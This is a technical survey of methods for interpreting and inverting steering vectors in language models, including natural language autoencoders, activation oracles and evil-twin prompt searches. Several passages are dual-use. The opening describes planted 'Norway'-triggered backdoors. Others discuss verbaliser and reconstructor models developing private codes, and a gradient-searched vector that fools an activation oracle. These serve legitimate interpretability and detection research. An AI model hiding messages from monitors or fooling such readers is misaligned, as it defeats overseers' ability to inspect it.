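De Schamphelaere and colleagues also planted backdoors in the model to test whether the generator could detect them. A small adapter detects a trigger word, such as "Norway", and adds a vector to the residual stream that makes the model write "rage, hate, destroy". This works like a steering vector that is active only when the trigger appears. Given the added direction, the generator named at least one of the planted words in 85% of samples, averaged over 32 adapters with ordinary trigger words. One sample for "Norway" began with hate and later included "The rage is contained behind walls". The 85% is an upper bound because the researchers tried both signs of each direction and kept the better result. Words planted by a different adapter appeared in only 0.4% of samples.

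But the texts barely activated the directions they described. They had this comparison for 16 of the adapters:

| Source of text | Best cosine with the added direction | Share of texts naming the planted words |
|---|---|---|
| Trained generator | 0.066 | most |
| Closest passages in a large corpus | 0.088 | 2% |
| Closest corpus passages to a random direction | 0.065 | – |

The corpus passages matched the vectors slightly better but almost never revealed what the vectors did. De Schamphelaere and colleagues claim that generated texts have one advantage over written descriptions, which is that anyone can check a text by running the model on it, but here that check would have rejected correct readings.

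A plausible explanation is that these directions make the model produce certain words but do not activate when it reads them, like some of the autoencoder features that Arad and colleagues examined. The generator may have learned to match such directions to related text in the first stage of training, where it saw decoder directions paired with passages about the same feature.

The generator also has trouble with directions that depend on the structure of a text. In a test on nearly 2,000 autoencoder features, it generated eight texts for each feature. None of the eight activated the feature for 38% of features tied to templates and 25% of those tied to lists and tables, compared with 1.6% of those tied to topics. A language model that saw 16 example passages could often write text that activated these features, so suitable text exists for many of them. The direction alone seems to leave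 out the context in which the feature is active.

Extra training on the missed features did not help. In one attempt, the generator learned to activate 26 of them but lost the ability to activate 304 others.

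## Natural language autoencoders and steering vectors

The generator built by De Schamphelaere and colleagues writes examples of text that activate a vector. A natural language autoencoder instead describes an activation, and a second model tests the description by reconstructing the activation from it. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues introduced the method at Anthropic in May 2026 in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. The descriptions often name what a steering vector adds, so they are useful for interpreting vectors. But a good reconstruction doesn't show that reading the description in a prompt would put the model in the same state.

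### The verbaliser and the reconstructor

The verbaliser and the reconstructor both start as copies of the target model, whose activations we want to understand. The verbaliser receives a fixed prompt to describe a vector, with the activation h in place of one token's embedding. It writes a description a few short paragraphs long. The reconstructor keeps only the target model's layers up to the one that h came from. It reads the description inside another fixed prompt, and a learned linear map turns its activation at the last token into ĥ, an estimate of h. Training minimises ‖h − ĥ‖², with activations scaled to length 1.

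An untrained verbaliser writes nonsense because it has never received a middle-layer activation in place of a word. Training therefore begins with a warm start, in which Claude Opus 4.5 reads snippets of text and lists what a language model would probably be using to predict the next words. The verbaliser learns to write these summaries from the activation at the end of each snippet, and the reconstructor learns to produce the activation from the summary. Reinforcement learning then rewards the verbaliser for descriptions that the reconstructor can turn into something close to h, while the reconstructor keeps learning from the new descriptions. A penalty keeps the verbaliser's writing close to the style it learned in the warm start.

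Fraser-Taliente and colleagues measure success by the fraction of variance explained:

FVE = 1 − (average of ‖h − ĥ‖²) / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²)

Here h̄ is the mean activation, so the score is 0 for always guessing the mean and 1 for perfect reconstruction. For example, if activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from the mean and the reconstructions have an average squared error of 0.15, the score is 0.7. The warm start typically reaches 0.3 to 0.4, and the finished autoencoders reach 0.6 to 0.8. For Gemma-3-27B, the second stage took a day and a half on 16 GPUs and raised the score from 0.38 to 0.71.

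### Invented details and hidden codes

The descriptions contain many false claims. In an example from Anthropic's announcement of the method, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the verbaliser's description included the false claim that a text contained the phrase "Wearing my white jacket". Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that claims about a text's general theme were right more often than claims about names or quotations, and that claims repeated at neighbouring tokens were more likely to be true. The rate of false claims stayed roughly flat throughout training, while reconstruction kept improving.

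The verbaliser and reconstructor could also develop a private code, since the reconstruction error doesn't depend on whether a person can read the text. In some early runs without a warm start, the descriptions became garbled while the score went up. To look for subtler codes, the researchers paraphrased the descriptions, shuffled their bullet points and translated them into French. None of these changes lowered the score much, so the reconstructor seems to rely mostly on the ordinary meaning of the words.

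### A description is not a prompt

Whether a text x produces a matching state depends on a(x), the target model's own activation for x. An autoencoder instead trains R(x), the reconstructor's output for x. R(x) can be exactly the right vector even when x puts the target model in a quite different state.

One of the paper's examples is a couplet that begins "He saw a carrot and had to grab it". At the end of this line, the verbaliser describes a playful verse, probably about a rabbit. If the target model read this description, it would be in the state of a model reading commentary on a poem, not one about to write the next line. Šekrst and Geld (2026) point out in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* that these two states lie in different regions of activation space, and that the reconstructor gets from one to the other through a learned map, which the target model lacks.

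A description might still work as a prompt for some vectors. A chat model that reads "the assistant answers in German" may well answer in German, but it would do so by following instructions, which the reconstruction score doesn't measure. An easy, direct test would be to put each description in the target model's prompt and measure how far the resulting activation is from the original. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues did not report this test.

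The exception is a verbaliser that repeats the original text word for word, since its output would be a perfect prompt for a natural activation. *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (Bazzani and Mossing, 2026) measured how much copying occurs on Qwen3-8B. Descriptions from a standard autoencoder shared a run of 2.8 consecutive tokens with the original text on average. The average rose to 11.2 tokens when the verbaliser received activations from 12 neighbouring positions. A reconstructor trained on only the last 12 tokens of the text, with no description, scored 0.64, compared with about 0.8 for the 12-position autoencoder. A verbaliser could therefore get much of the score by quoting the latest words. With a steered activation, though, copying would return the original prompt and leave out the steering.

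### Naming a concept after steering

Bazzani and Mossing tested whether the verbaliser notices steering at all. They made difference-of-means vectors for 58 concepts, using 64 pairs of passages for each, and dropped one concept, xylophones, because its vector didn't make Qwen3-8B talk about xylophones. They added each vector v at layer 12, at every token of 48 web documents:

h + αmv

Here v has length 1 and m is the typical length of an activation at that layer, so at a strength of 1 the added vector is as long as a typical activation there. The verbaliser then described the activation at layer 24, the layer it was trained on, and a second model judged whether the description was noticeably about the concept.

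Bazzani and Mossing varied the strength but plot the rates only as curves, without stating them. Their main finding is that the verbaliser named the concept more reliably from activations at layers 12 and 18 than from those at layer 24, despite its training. By layer 24, the model has processed the steered activation through 12 more layers, so the verbaliser has to recognise the vector's later effects instead of the vector itself. A version that reads layers 8 to 35 together was more sensitive to steering, which they consider unsurprising because those layers include the one where they add the vector.

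Bazzani and Mossing trained one version of the verbaliser for 50 more rounds, rewarding claims that matched the text and penalising those that didn't. It then made fewer false claims, but also named fewer of the steered concepts. This makes sense because a concept added by a vector isn't in the text, so a verbaliser that has learned to keep to the text will tend to leave it out.

Describing a behaviour is harder than naming a topic, but Fraser-Taliente and colleagues have some evidence from a vector that is closer to a behaviour. They subtracted the activations for a control prompt from those for a prompt telling Claude Opus 4.6 that it was being tested, then added the resulting vector at every layer, scaled to about a tenth of the length of a typical activation. On all six evaluations, adding the vector increased the share of transcripts in which at least one description mentioned a test,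 and subtracting it reduced that share. The verbaliser's descriptions can therefore reflect a fairly small shift in how the model represents its situation, at least when someone reads descriptions from 50 tokens per transcript.

A description could omit the steering completely and still get about the same reconstruction score as usual. In the earlier example with a score of 0.7, the average squared error was 0.15, so a typical reconstruction is off by √0.15, or about 0.39. A steering vector a tenth as long as the activation moves the activation by only 0.1.

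### Describing the difference between two activations

We could also give the verbaliser the steering vector alone. *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, by Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026), tests something close to this with the autoencoders that Anthropic released for four open models ranging from 7 to 70 billion parameters.

Their first experiment is a version of a well-known exercise with word vectors, in which "king" minus "man" plus "woman" gives roughly "queen". The terms can be regrouped:

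h(king) + h(woman) − h(man) = h(woman) + [h(king) − h(man)]

The part in square brackets is a steering vector made from a single pair, like the "Love" minus "Hate" vector. The whole sum is therefore the activation for "woman" steered with a strength of 1, although Blasi Núñez and colleagues don't describe it this way. Over about 30,000 such combinations, with activations taken at the word itself, 80–87% of the descriptions contained the right fourth word, depending on the model. The subtracted word almost never appeared, so the verbaliser's output depends on the vector's sign.

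This is good evidence that a verbaliser can read a steered activation without just repeating the original word. In a control, Blasi Núñez and colleagues kept only the cases where descriptions of the third word alone ("woman" in the example) never mentioned the answer, and the combined vector still produced it 77–82% of the time. But the result depends on token position. Qwen2.5-7B's rate fell to 54% at the token that opens the assistant's turn, and at the next token no model's descriptions mentioned any of the four words. Akar added the German vector at formatting tokens like these.

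A bare difference is harder to read because it lacks the components that all activations share. Blasi Núñez and colleagues took models that other researchers had fine-tuned to conceal a secret word, ran each one and its original on the same neutral prompts, and took the difference between their activations. At the best positions, the descriptions revealed the secret word for most of the fine-tuned models. At positions within the user's prompt, the success rate was below 30% for most models, even when only one of four descriptions had to contain the word.

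Broader changes were harder to identify. Three other models had been fine-tuned on harmful financial, medical or sports advice, and an AI auditor had to work out what the fine-tuning had done. The auditor averaged 2.67 out of 5 with the descriptions, 1.80 when it could only query the models, and 3.55 with a method that combines steering with the logit lens. Most descriptions opened with a genre label, such as a blog-style article, and mentioned the actual subject only in passing, so the auditor mistook the genre for the effect of the fine-tuning.

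More training on differences helped one model much more than the other. Blasi Núñez and colleagues added a reward for naming the right word and trained the verbalisers on six of the fine-tuned models. On seven others, Qwen2.5-7B's verbaliser named the secret word in 35.8% of descriptions, up from 9.2%, and rarely named another model's word. For Gemma-3-12B, the rate rose only from 5.9% to 10.0%. Rewarding a known label was a weakness of the translator for soft prompts, but it is less of a problem here because each model was fine-tuned on its secret word, so the label is more likely to be right.

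A simpler remedy is to restore what subtraction removed by mixing in an average activation. The forum post *Explaining SAE features with foreign natural language* tried this with single directions from a sparse autoencoder. Another team had already found that a verbaliser gives sensible descriptions of such directions. The post used directions from Qwen and a verbaliser from Gemma, with a fitted linear map between the two models. Mixing in Gemma's average activation seemed to improve the descriptions. The post measured how much more similar they were to the Qwen verbaliser's description of the same direction than to its descriptions of other directions. This difference rose from 0.16 to 0.21, but with only 45 directions, the gain is uncertain. The map also introduced errors, such as turning a feature for preparing food into one for preparing mushrooms.

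### Turning an edited description into a steering vector

The reconstructor can also turn text into a steering vector, the reverse of inversion. Suppose e is the verbaliser's description of an activation and e′ is the same description after someone has edited it. The steering vector is then

Δ = R(e′) − R(e)

For the carrot couplet, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse" throughout the description and changed related words to match, such as "carrots" to "cheese". They added the resulting vector, Δ, to the model's activation at the end of the first line. When the vector was strong enough, Claude Opus 4.6 stopped ending the second line with "rabbit" and wrote lines such as "His hunger was like a ferocious mouse". This worked about half the time, and some of the other completions were odd. Replacing the activation with the edited reconstruction had no effect on this model,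 although it worked on Claude Haiku 3.5 with an autoencoder trained at a better layer. A description can therefore provide a useful steering direction even when its reconstruction is not good enough to replace the whole activation.

In a second experiment, a system prompt rewarded even numbers while the user asked for an odd number, and the model usually gave an even one. The researchers edited the description to say that even numbers were penalised. Steering with the resulting difference vector produced odd answers more often than steering with a random vector. The effect was fragile, and the underlying behaviour did not seem to replicate on Anthropic's public interface.

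Vitenko (2026), in *VERS*, applied the same idea to a model's reasoning. Reasoning models often interrupt themselves with "Wait" to check their work, and Vitenko wanted a vector that would make Qwen3-1.7B do this less often. Vitenko found 35 points in one solved problem, each just before an interruption, and had a verbaliser describe the activation at each point. The last paragraph of a description predicts what comes next, so Vitenko replaced it with a fixed text in which the derivation continues. The vector is the average of the 35 resulting differences, each scaled to length 1.

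Before averaging, Vitenko checked whether single edits have their stated effects. The table gives the percentage of continuations in which the next paragraph opened with doubt.

| Vector added at one paragraph break | Before an ordinary paragraph | Before "Wait" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 8.8 | 96.5 |
| Edit predicting doubt | 35.1 | 96.7 |
| Edit predicting continuation | 6.5 | 74.2 |
| Random vector of the same length | 6.5 | 94.1 |

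Each edit had the intended effect where an effect was possible. The vector's effects therefore depend on what the edited text means, at least in these two cases.

Vitenko then added the averaged vector at every paragraph break after the first 256 tokens and compared this method with others, including the readable prompt "Solve concisely. Avoid repeating calculations or explanations." These are the results on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems.

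| Method | Tokens saved | Doubting paragraphs removed | Change in accuracy (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vector from edited descriptions | 31.3% | 88.9% | −3.05 |
| Ordinary difference-of-means vector | 20.1% | 77.3% | −1.45 |
| Concision prompt | 23.9% | 29% | −1.75 |

On GSM8K, a set of easier problems, the vector saved 45.8% of tokens and the prompt 34.9%. The prompt achieves about three quarters of the vector's saving on both sets, but it affects the model's behaviour quite differently. The vector mostly stops the model from doubting itself, while the prompt leaves most of the doubt in place and presumably shortens the rest of the output. An instruction not to double-check might come closer, but the vector also has side effects, such as making the model switch into Chinese in 37% of its answers to competition problems.

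Vitenko also found that the vectors depend heavily on how the text is worded. Five paraphrases of the replacement text gave vectors with an average cosine similarity of only 0.754. This is compatible with the finding that paraphrasing hardly affects reconstruction, because subtraction makes small differences relatively larger. Suppose R(e) = (10, 0, 0), an edit gives (10, 4, 0), and a paraphrase of the edit gives (10, 4, 3). The two edited reconstructions have a cosine of 0.96, but subtracting R(e) leaves (0, 4, 0) and (0, 4, 3), which have a cosine of 0.8.

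Opposite texts also do not give opposite vectors. The vector from the edit predicting doubt was nearly orthogonal to the one from the edit predicting continuation, with a cosine of 0.02. Applying the doubt vector throughout a solution did not make the model doubt more, whereas reversing the continuation vector nearly doubled the number of doubting paragraphs, even at a quarter of the usual strength. Vitenko suggests that the descriptions at these 35 points already predicted doubt, so editing them to predict more of it changed little.

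It is also unclear whether the verbaliser contributes anything to the result, because Vitenko did not test vectors that the reconstructor makes from hand-written texts alone. If those worked just as well, the experiment would show that the reconstructor can turn instructions into vectors, but not that the verbaliser's descriptions are accurate.

### Identifying a state without explaining it

Šekrst and Geld object that reconstruction tests only whether a description contains enough information to identify an activation. They imagine a description with two claims, that a state responds to words like "sorry" and that it is the model deciding to soften bad news. The first claim may be enough to reconstruct the activation. The second could then be false without affecting the score, unless its wording happened to change the reconstruction.

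Fraser-Taliente and colleagues take the result of the experiment with even numbers as evidence that the description captured the model's belief about what would be rewarded. Šekrst and Geld reply that the edit's meaning ends up in the steering vector, and that adding this vector may therefore work much like a prompt telling the model that even numbers are penalised. If they are right, that prompt would be a readable inverse of the vector, at least in its effect on behaviour. Comparing the effects of the prompt and the vector on the same requests would test this, but neither paper reports such a comparison.

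Fraser-Taliente and colleagues had already conceded part of the objection. They recommend treating descriptions as hypotheses, and they checked their case studies by other means. They also found that deleting a true claim from a description hurt reconstruction more than deleting a false one, although the difference was noisy. Šekrst and Geld reply that all of these claims were about the input text, not about what the model was doing with it.

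Denamganaï (2026), in *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders*, tested a related worry by using the reconstructor to choose which of two descriptions matched an activation. It chose the right description over one of a different conversation in all 320 comparisons. When the alternative was the same description with one claim made false, it chose the original only 60.2% of the time, which is hardly distinguishable from guessing given 35 comparisons and a standard error of 6.7 points. However, Denamganaï treated the verbaliser's descriptions as true. These often contain invented details, so some of the edits may have replaced one false claim with another.

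The objection is less serious for steering vectors than for the hidden beliefs that Šekrst and Geld are mainly concerned with. Researchers can't directly observe whether a model believes it is being tested, but they can add a steering vector and see what the model does. If a vector is described as making the model agree with its user, a few dozen steered answers will show whether it does. Šekrst and Geld propose checking descriptions in general in a similar way, by editing a claim, turning the edit into a vector and seeing whether the model's behaviour changes as expected if the claim is right.

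### Vectors that fool an activation reader

The forum post *Dreaming Vectors* examines whether a model that reads activations can report a concept that a vector doesn't produce. It uses an activation oracle, a model trained to answer questions about activations, rather than a natural language autoencoder. The target model was Gemma 2 9B. Gradient descent adjusted a vector, starting from noise, until the oracle gave "Bird" a probability of over 99% when asked which group of animals the model was thinking about.

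This vector also worked for steering. When asked to name five animals, the unsteered model listed an elephant, a giraffe, a dolphin, a tiger and a penguin. With the vector added at layer 21, the model listed a sparrow, a robin, a blue jay, a cardinal and a wren.

The author then searched for a second vector that the oracle would also interpret as "Bird" but that would change the target model as little as possible. The search penalized the mean squared change in the final layer's activations on neutral prompts, which was 52 for the first vector and 1.5 for the second. The oracle interpreted the second vector as "Bird" with the same confidence, but the steered model listed a dog, a cat, an elephant, a giraffe and a lion. The vector did change the list, but not in the way the oracle's interpretation implied. At more than three times the strength, the model's output became repetitive and still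 included no birds.

The result for birds held up in three attempts, but it was the only reliable case. For other concepts, including sycophancy and the user's gender, even the ordinary vectors steered the model only some of the time. The fooling vector also came from a deliberate search, and a difference of means is unlikely to fool the oracle by accident. Still, the result shows that a confident reading doesn't guarantee the corresponding behaviour. Part of the reason may be that the oracle receives the vector near its first layer and can process it through almost the whole network, while the target model receives it halfway through.

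A natural language autoencoder has a safeguard that an oracle lacks. If its verbaliser described the fooling vector as "birds", the reconstructor would probably return something like an ordinary bird activation, and the poor match with the original vector would be a warning. But the match might also be poor for the first bird vector, which does steer the model. Nearly all the vectors found by gradient descent had a cosine below 0.05 with difference-of-means vectors for the same concept, including vectors that changed the model's answers as intended.

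## What it means when only unreadable text works

When a search for a vector's inverse returns only gibberish, a readable text that works may still exist. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) took ordinary prompts and searched for other strings with the same effect on a model. The searches mostly returned gibberish, even though each original prompt was a perfect readable solution.

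### Evil twins

Suppose the original prompt p* is "Describe the star formation process." Melamed and colleagues sampled 100 answers d from the chat model Vicuna-7B and searched for the string p that makes those answers most probable, which means maximising the sum of log P(d | p). This is the same as minimising an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence between the two prompts:

KL = average over answers d of [ log P(d | p*) − log P(d | p) ]

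The divergence is zero only if every possible answer has the same probability under both prompts. It doesn't measure activations, so the search is for a match in behaviour, though a very strict one.

For comparison, GPT-4 read the 100 answers and guessed the prompt. Its guess, "What leads to the creation of new stars?", had a divergence of 16.3. The GCG search found "Produ bundculesтикcation of stars efect", with a divergence of 4.4. If the logarithms are natural, a typical answer is about 80 times less probable after the garbled string than after the original prompt, and about 12 million times less probable after GPT-4's question. These factors build up over a whole answer, so over 100 tokens, a divergence of 4.4 is a difference of only about 4.5% per token.

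Across 100 prompts, the strings found by search matched the original prompt better than GPT-4's guess 92% of the time when the search started from that guess, and 54% of the time when it started from arbitrary tokens. Adding a fluency penalty made the match worse. The penalised strings still matched better than GPT-4's guesses in 81% of cases, but worse than the unpenalised strings in 70%.

This loss is better evidence of a weak search than of a conflict between fluency and effect. The original prompt is fluent and has a divergence of zero, so it scores better than the garbled strings on both parts of the penalised objective. A perfect search with a moderate penalty would have returned the original prompt or something very close to it. Instead, the penalty seems to have blocked some of the search's paths to better prompts.

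The strings also worked on models that played no part in the search. Melamed and colleagues gave 100 of them to 14 models, and GPT-4 rated how well each response answered the original prompt. Vicuna-7B, the model used in the search, got the top rating for 71 strings, Gemini Pro for 75, GPT-4 for 62 and Claude 3 Haiku, the lowest, for 36. If the strings only exploited a quirk in Vicuna's weights, they should have failed on Gemini.

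### What the strings contain

This transfer happens partly because many of the strings keep pieces of the original. For example, the twin of "Name two ways to aerate soil." is "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno", in which "két" is Hungarian for "two".

In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) tested which tokens matter in such strings. They searched for ten-token prompts that make Pythia-6.9B write a chosen continuation word for word, then deleted or replaced individual tokens. They could delete about a fifth of the tokens with no effect, but almost never the last one, which usually led naturally into the continuation. Some of the other tokens were fillers, which many unrelated tokens could replace. The rest were keywords, which only related words could replace, such as "Iran" for "Tehran". Swapping a keyword sometimes changed the output in a sensible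 way. With "Toronto" in place of "Phoenix", the continuation named the largest city in Canada instead of the largest in Arizona.

Ordinary text also contains many tokens that models don't need. Rakotonirina and colleagues deleted 61% of the tokens in natural prompts from Wikipedia without changing the continuation. Models may simply tolerate a lot of noise, and nothing in an unconstrained search favors removing it.

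By contrast, when Melamed and colleagues replaced single tokens with a placeholder for unknown words, the evil twins degraded more than the original prompts did, so nearly every token seemed to matter. But the tests differ in two ways. A placeholder is an odd token that might disrupt its neighbours, whereas Rakotonirina and colleagues tried 10,000 common tokens at each position and counted the ones that worked. Melamed and colleagues also tested whether the prompt preserved a whole distribution of answers, which is harder than preserving one continuation.

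Garbled strings can even hold facts a model has never seen. In *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025) shuffled the words of short passages, inserted exclamation marks, and searched for strings that two small models could translate back into the original. They gave these strings to five other models and asked plainly worded questions about their content. The table gives the average share of correct answers.

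| Form of the passage | Facts about invented entities | Simple arithmetic problems |
|---|---|---|
| Original | 98% | 88% |
| Garbled by the search | 80% | 54% |
| Shuffled, without a search | 54% | 27% |

The search therefore added something the models could use beyond the original words. However, it started from those words, and results were much worse when Duan and colleagues excluded them. This is good evidence that models can read badly damaged language, but weaker evidence that they share a language of their own.

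An evil twin can match the original prompt's outputs without matching its activations. In *Demystifying optimized prompts in language models*, Melamed, McCabe and Huang (2025) trained simple classifiers that distinguished twins from their originals with high accuracy, even from a small part of the last token's activation. In chat models, the logit lens gave similar predictions for both prompts in the early layers, increasingly different ones in the middle layers, and similar ones again in the last few. Researchers usually add steering vectors in the middle layers, so similar outputs are little evidence that the activations match there. However, a classifier can use any consistent difference, including the presence of rare tokens, so its accuracy doesn't show how large the difference is.

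### Why readable solutions are hard to hit

A search that ignores readability will seldom end on readable text, because so little of the space is readable. With a vocabulary of 50,000, each token carries log₂ 50,000, or about 15.6 bits. A string of 20 tokens carries 312 bits, so there are 2³¹², or about 10⁹⁴, such strings. Fluent text with a perplexity of 20 carries only log₂ 20, or about 4.3 bits per token. That comes to 86 bits, or about 10²⁶ strings. The readable share is therefore

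(20 / 50,000)²⁰ = (1 / 2,500)²⁰ ≈ 10⁻⁶⁸

Suppose one readable string in a million has the effect we want, but only one unreadable string in 10³⁰ does. A readable string is then 10²⁴ times as likely to work. But there are so many more unreadable strings that 10⁶⁴ of them work, compared with 10²⁰ readable ones, so a solution picked at random will almost certainly be gibberish. This result hardly depends on the exact perplexity of readable text. Even at a perplexity of 121, which is on the high side for short snippets, 20 tokens carry only 138 bits, or about 10⁴² readable strings.

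Real searches follow gradients from a starting text rather than picking solutions at random, so a search that starts from readable text could stay near it. But a 20-token sentence has a million possible single-token changes, and perhaps a few hundred of them leave it fluent. This may be why Akar's search did not clearly improve when it started from a readable request for German.

### Sampling prompts under a language prior

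One remedy is to weight each string by how likely someone would be to write it. Nando Tezoh, Umar and colleagues (2026), in *BayesPrompt*, argue that ordinary prompt search is ill-posed, because the target alone does not single out a sensible solution. For a target answer a, they therefore look for questions q according to

P(q | a) ∝ P(a | q) × P(q)

The prior P(q) is the probability a language model assigns to the question before taking the answer into account. The formula has the same form as InverseScope's, but uses the probability of the answer instead of closeness to an activation.

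The prior easily outweighs the numerical advantage of random strings. A fluent 20-token question has a log prior probability at least 226 bits higher than that of a typical random string. If the question gives the right answer a probability of one in 1,000, even a string that guaranteed the answer could make up only 10 of those bits.

BayesPrompt then draws samples from this distribution instead of looking for its peak. It uses the Metropolis–Hastings algorithm, a standard way to sample from a distribution that is too large to list:

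1. Start from a question written by a reverse model, which has learned to produce a question backwards from its answer.
2. Propose a small edit. This is a replacement 60% of the time, an insertion 20% and a deletion 20%. New tokens come from a language model's predictions for that position.
3. Accept the edited question q′ with probability min(1, r), where

r = [ P(a | q′) P(q′) × chance of proposing q from q′ ] / [ P(a | q) P(q) × chance of proposing q′ from q ]

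4. Repeat many times and keep the final question.

If the algorithm is equally likely to propose either edit and q′ scores half as well as q, it accepts q′ half the time. It can therefore pass through a worse wording to reach a better one.

Nando Tezoh and colleagues tested this on 371 trivia questions with a fine-tuned Llama-3.2-1B. A language-model judge picked the question most likely to draw out the target answer. It chose BayesPrompt's question 329 times, PEZ's 23 times, and GCG's 13 times without the prior and 6 times with it. BayesPrompt's questions were also the most fluent, though the model gave the answer a slightly lower probability after them than after the real questions. GCG without the prior produced gibberish, after which the model gave the answer a higher probability than after the real questions.

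The margin of 329 wins overstates the benefit of sampling. The other methods started from random text, and the judge was instructed to consider naturalness and non-English characters. When GCG with the prior also started from the reverse model's question, it came close to BayesPrompt on fluency and the probability of the answer. Much of the gain seems to come from the prior together with a good starting point.

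The questions BayesPrompt samples also often differ from the original ones. For the answer "Roger Federer", the original question was who has won the most Wimbledon singles titles, and BayesPrompt returned "who won the world's best men's player award in 2018 tennis wikipedia page". For "Sebastian Vettel", the original question was who the youngest Formula 1 world champion is. BayesPrompt returned "what is the most racing drivers worldwide today", which the model answered with Lewis Hamilton. A short answer fits many questions, and the prior favours common phrasing over the details that would identify the original question.

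A steered activation has thousands of entries, so it contains much more information about the text behind it. To adapt the method, one could replace P(a | q) with exp(−β × squared distance to the steered activation). The constant β would set how much closeness counts relative to fluency. If β were too small, the samples would be ordinary sentences unrelated to the vector, and if it were too large, they would be gibberish again.

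A strong prior also creates a risk that readable text comes from the prior rather than the target. Suhail, Naidu and colleagues (2026), in *PTP*, avoid this when they recover prompts from a model's responses. They train their inverse model from scratch, mostly on text generated by the target model, because a model trained on ordinary text might just guess a typical prompt. For steering vectors, a simple check could be to run the same sampler on random vectors of the same length. If it produced equally plausible instructions for those, the instructions for the real vector would be weak evidence of what that vector does.

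### Reasons a search might return only gibberish

The most ordinary explanation is a weak search. This is more likely if repeated runs end in different strings with very different scores, or if scores keep improving with more computing time. The clearest evidence is a readable text that scores better than anything the search found, as the original prompts do in the evil-twin experiments.

The objective may instead be too strict. GPT-4's version of the soil prompt was "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which left out only the request for two ways. Most people would accept that as a rough paraphrase, yet its divergence was 19.4, compared with 3.7 for the gibberish. If readable text appears when we match fewer token positions, or match behaviour instead of activations, the original objective was too strict. If fair paraphrases of a known instruction score worse than gibberish, the objective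 rewards something other than the instruction's general meaning.

A string may also work for reasons other than its meaning. Some persona prompts worked by token priming, where an answer letter in the prompt made the model more likely to output that letter. We could test for this by replacing the string's keywords with synonyms, changing the answer format or trying another model. A string that works through its meaning should still work after most of these changes.

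Readable text can also work this way. In *Spurious Prompts*, Batorski, Pourhadi and colleagues (2026) had a language model write system prompts in plain English without any vocabulary related to a task, then kept the prompts that most improved accuracy. On seven benchmarks, these prompts raised Qwen3.5-27B's average accuracy to 73.2%, compared with 68.0% for a method that optimises relevant instructions. The prompts are fluent but explain nothing about the task. Hewitt and colleagues use the term "machine-only synonyms" for words like "lack", which shortened Gemma's answers for no reason that a person would guess.

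Batorski and colleagues also compared these prompts with deliberate gibberish on GPQA, a set of difficult science questions. These are the results for Qwen3.5-27B, in per cent.

| Goal | Plain instruction or standard prompt | Readable, off-topic prompt | Gibberish |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer correctly | 41.1 | 54.4 | 55.2 |
| Answer incorrectly | 71.1 | 72.2 | 63.3 |
| Always choose option A | 92.2 | 99.7 | 56.7 |

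Gibberish was as good as English for raising accuracy but much worse for the most specific goal, which suggests that meaning helps more when the target behaviour is narrow. Batorski and colleagues go further and conclude that steering a model towards a specific output requires a coherent narrative, but their experiment doesn't show that. A language model wrote the gibberish on request, and a gradient search might have found gibberish that worked better. The readable prompts for option A were also not truly off-topic, since the instructions for writing them asked for themes of being first.

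They also report that their prompts transfer poorly, which would suggest that the prompts don't work through their meaning. Transfer between tasks is clearly poor. A prompt found on medical questions gave OLMo-3-7B 14.2% accuracy on school mathematics, compared with 89.7% for a prompt found on mathematics. The evidence on transfer between models is mixed, because the raw scores also reflect each model's capability. On medical questions, OLMo's prompt gave Qwen3.5-0.8B 38.0% accuracy, close to the 40.2% Qwen reached with its own prompt. The gap was larger on school mathematics, at 37.8% against 53.2%.

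Sometimes only unreadable text works because the vector mixes several effects. Suppose v is the sum of a "reply in German" direction and a "be brief" direction, equally long and at right angles. A sentence that reproduces the first perfectly but misses the second still leaves 1/√2, or 71%, of the original distance to the target. A garbled string that captures part of both, plus some accidental details, could easily score better. Different runs might also return keywords for different effects. The best evidence that the vector is a mixture would be to split it into parts and find a readable text for each.

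Finally, there may be no short wording with the same effect. In that case, the best readable match should improve steadily as we allow longer texts or add examples, but no sentence-length prompt should come close. This is plausible for the soft prompts that Zhang, Yang and colleagues trained to imitate reinforcement learning, whose effects written instructions could barely reproduce. But a weak search would also miss a short wording that exists, so we can't tell from the failure alone which explanation is right.

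### Planting a known instruction

We can separate them by building a vector whose readable inverse we already know. We choose an instruction such as "End every answer with a question", record the activations with and without it over many user questions, and average the differences. We then run the search without giving the instruction to it or to any model that helps it. The method passes if it recovers the instruction or a paraphrase, which we check by having someone read the recovered text and pick the matching instruction from a list.

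We can also tell whether the search or the objective is the problem by comparing the planted instruction's score with that of the gibberish the search returned. If the planted instruction scores better, the search failed to find a better solution. If it scores worse, the gibberish is the better solution under the objective, and a stronger search won't help.

A sensible test would get harder in stages. It could start with a single question at a strength of 1, where a perfect match exists, as it did for the "Love" minus "Hate" vector. It could then use the average over many questions, then a strength of 2, and then a vector made from answers that show the behaviour instead of prompts that request it. If recovery works at one stage and fails at the next, we know which change caused the failure.

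Skapars, Manino and colleagues (2025) ran a similar control for outputs in *GPT, But Backwards*. They fed a model a string of random tokens, recorded the probabilities it gave to every possible next token, and tried to recover the string from those probabilities. Their method, SODA, lets each position hold a weighted blend of all the tokens in the vocabulary, adjusts the weights by gradient descent, and regularly checks whether the top-weighted tokens solve the problem. The table gives the percentage of strings SODA recovered exactly.

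| Model | Vocabulary | 3 tokens | 5 tokens | 8 tokens | 10 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| TinyStories-33M | 50,257 | 100.0 | 98.5 | 66.0 | 13.6 |
| GPT-2 XL | 50,257 | 99.7 | 92.2 | 10.6 | 0.3 |
| Qwen-2.5-3B | 151,936 | 93.8 | 42.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

SODA recovers about four times as many strings as the best earlier method, but it found almost none of the ten-token strings in the two larger models, even though a solution existed every time. The test strings were random, unlike instructions, and with several restarts SODA recovered some natural text of up to 17 tokens. An inverse also needn't be exact, since a paraphrase would do. Still, the table shows that a good search can quickly go from nearly always succeeding to nearly always failing, which nobody could have known without planted answers.

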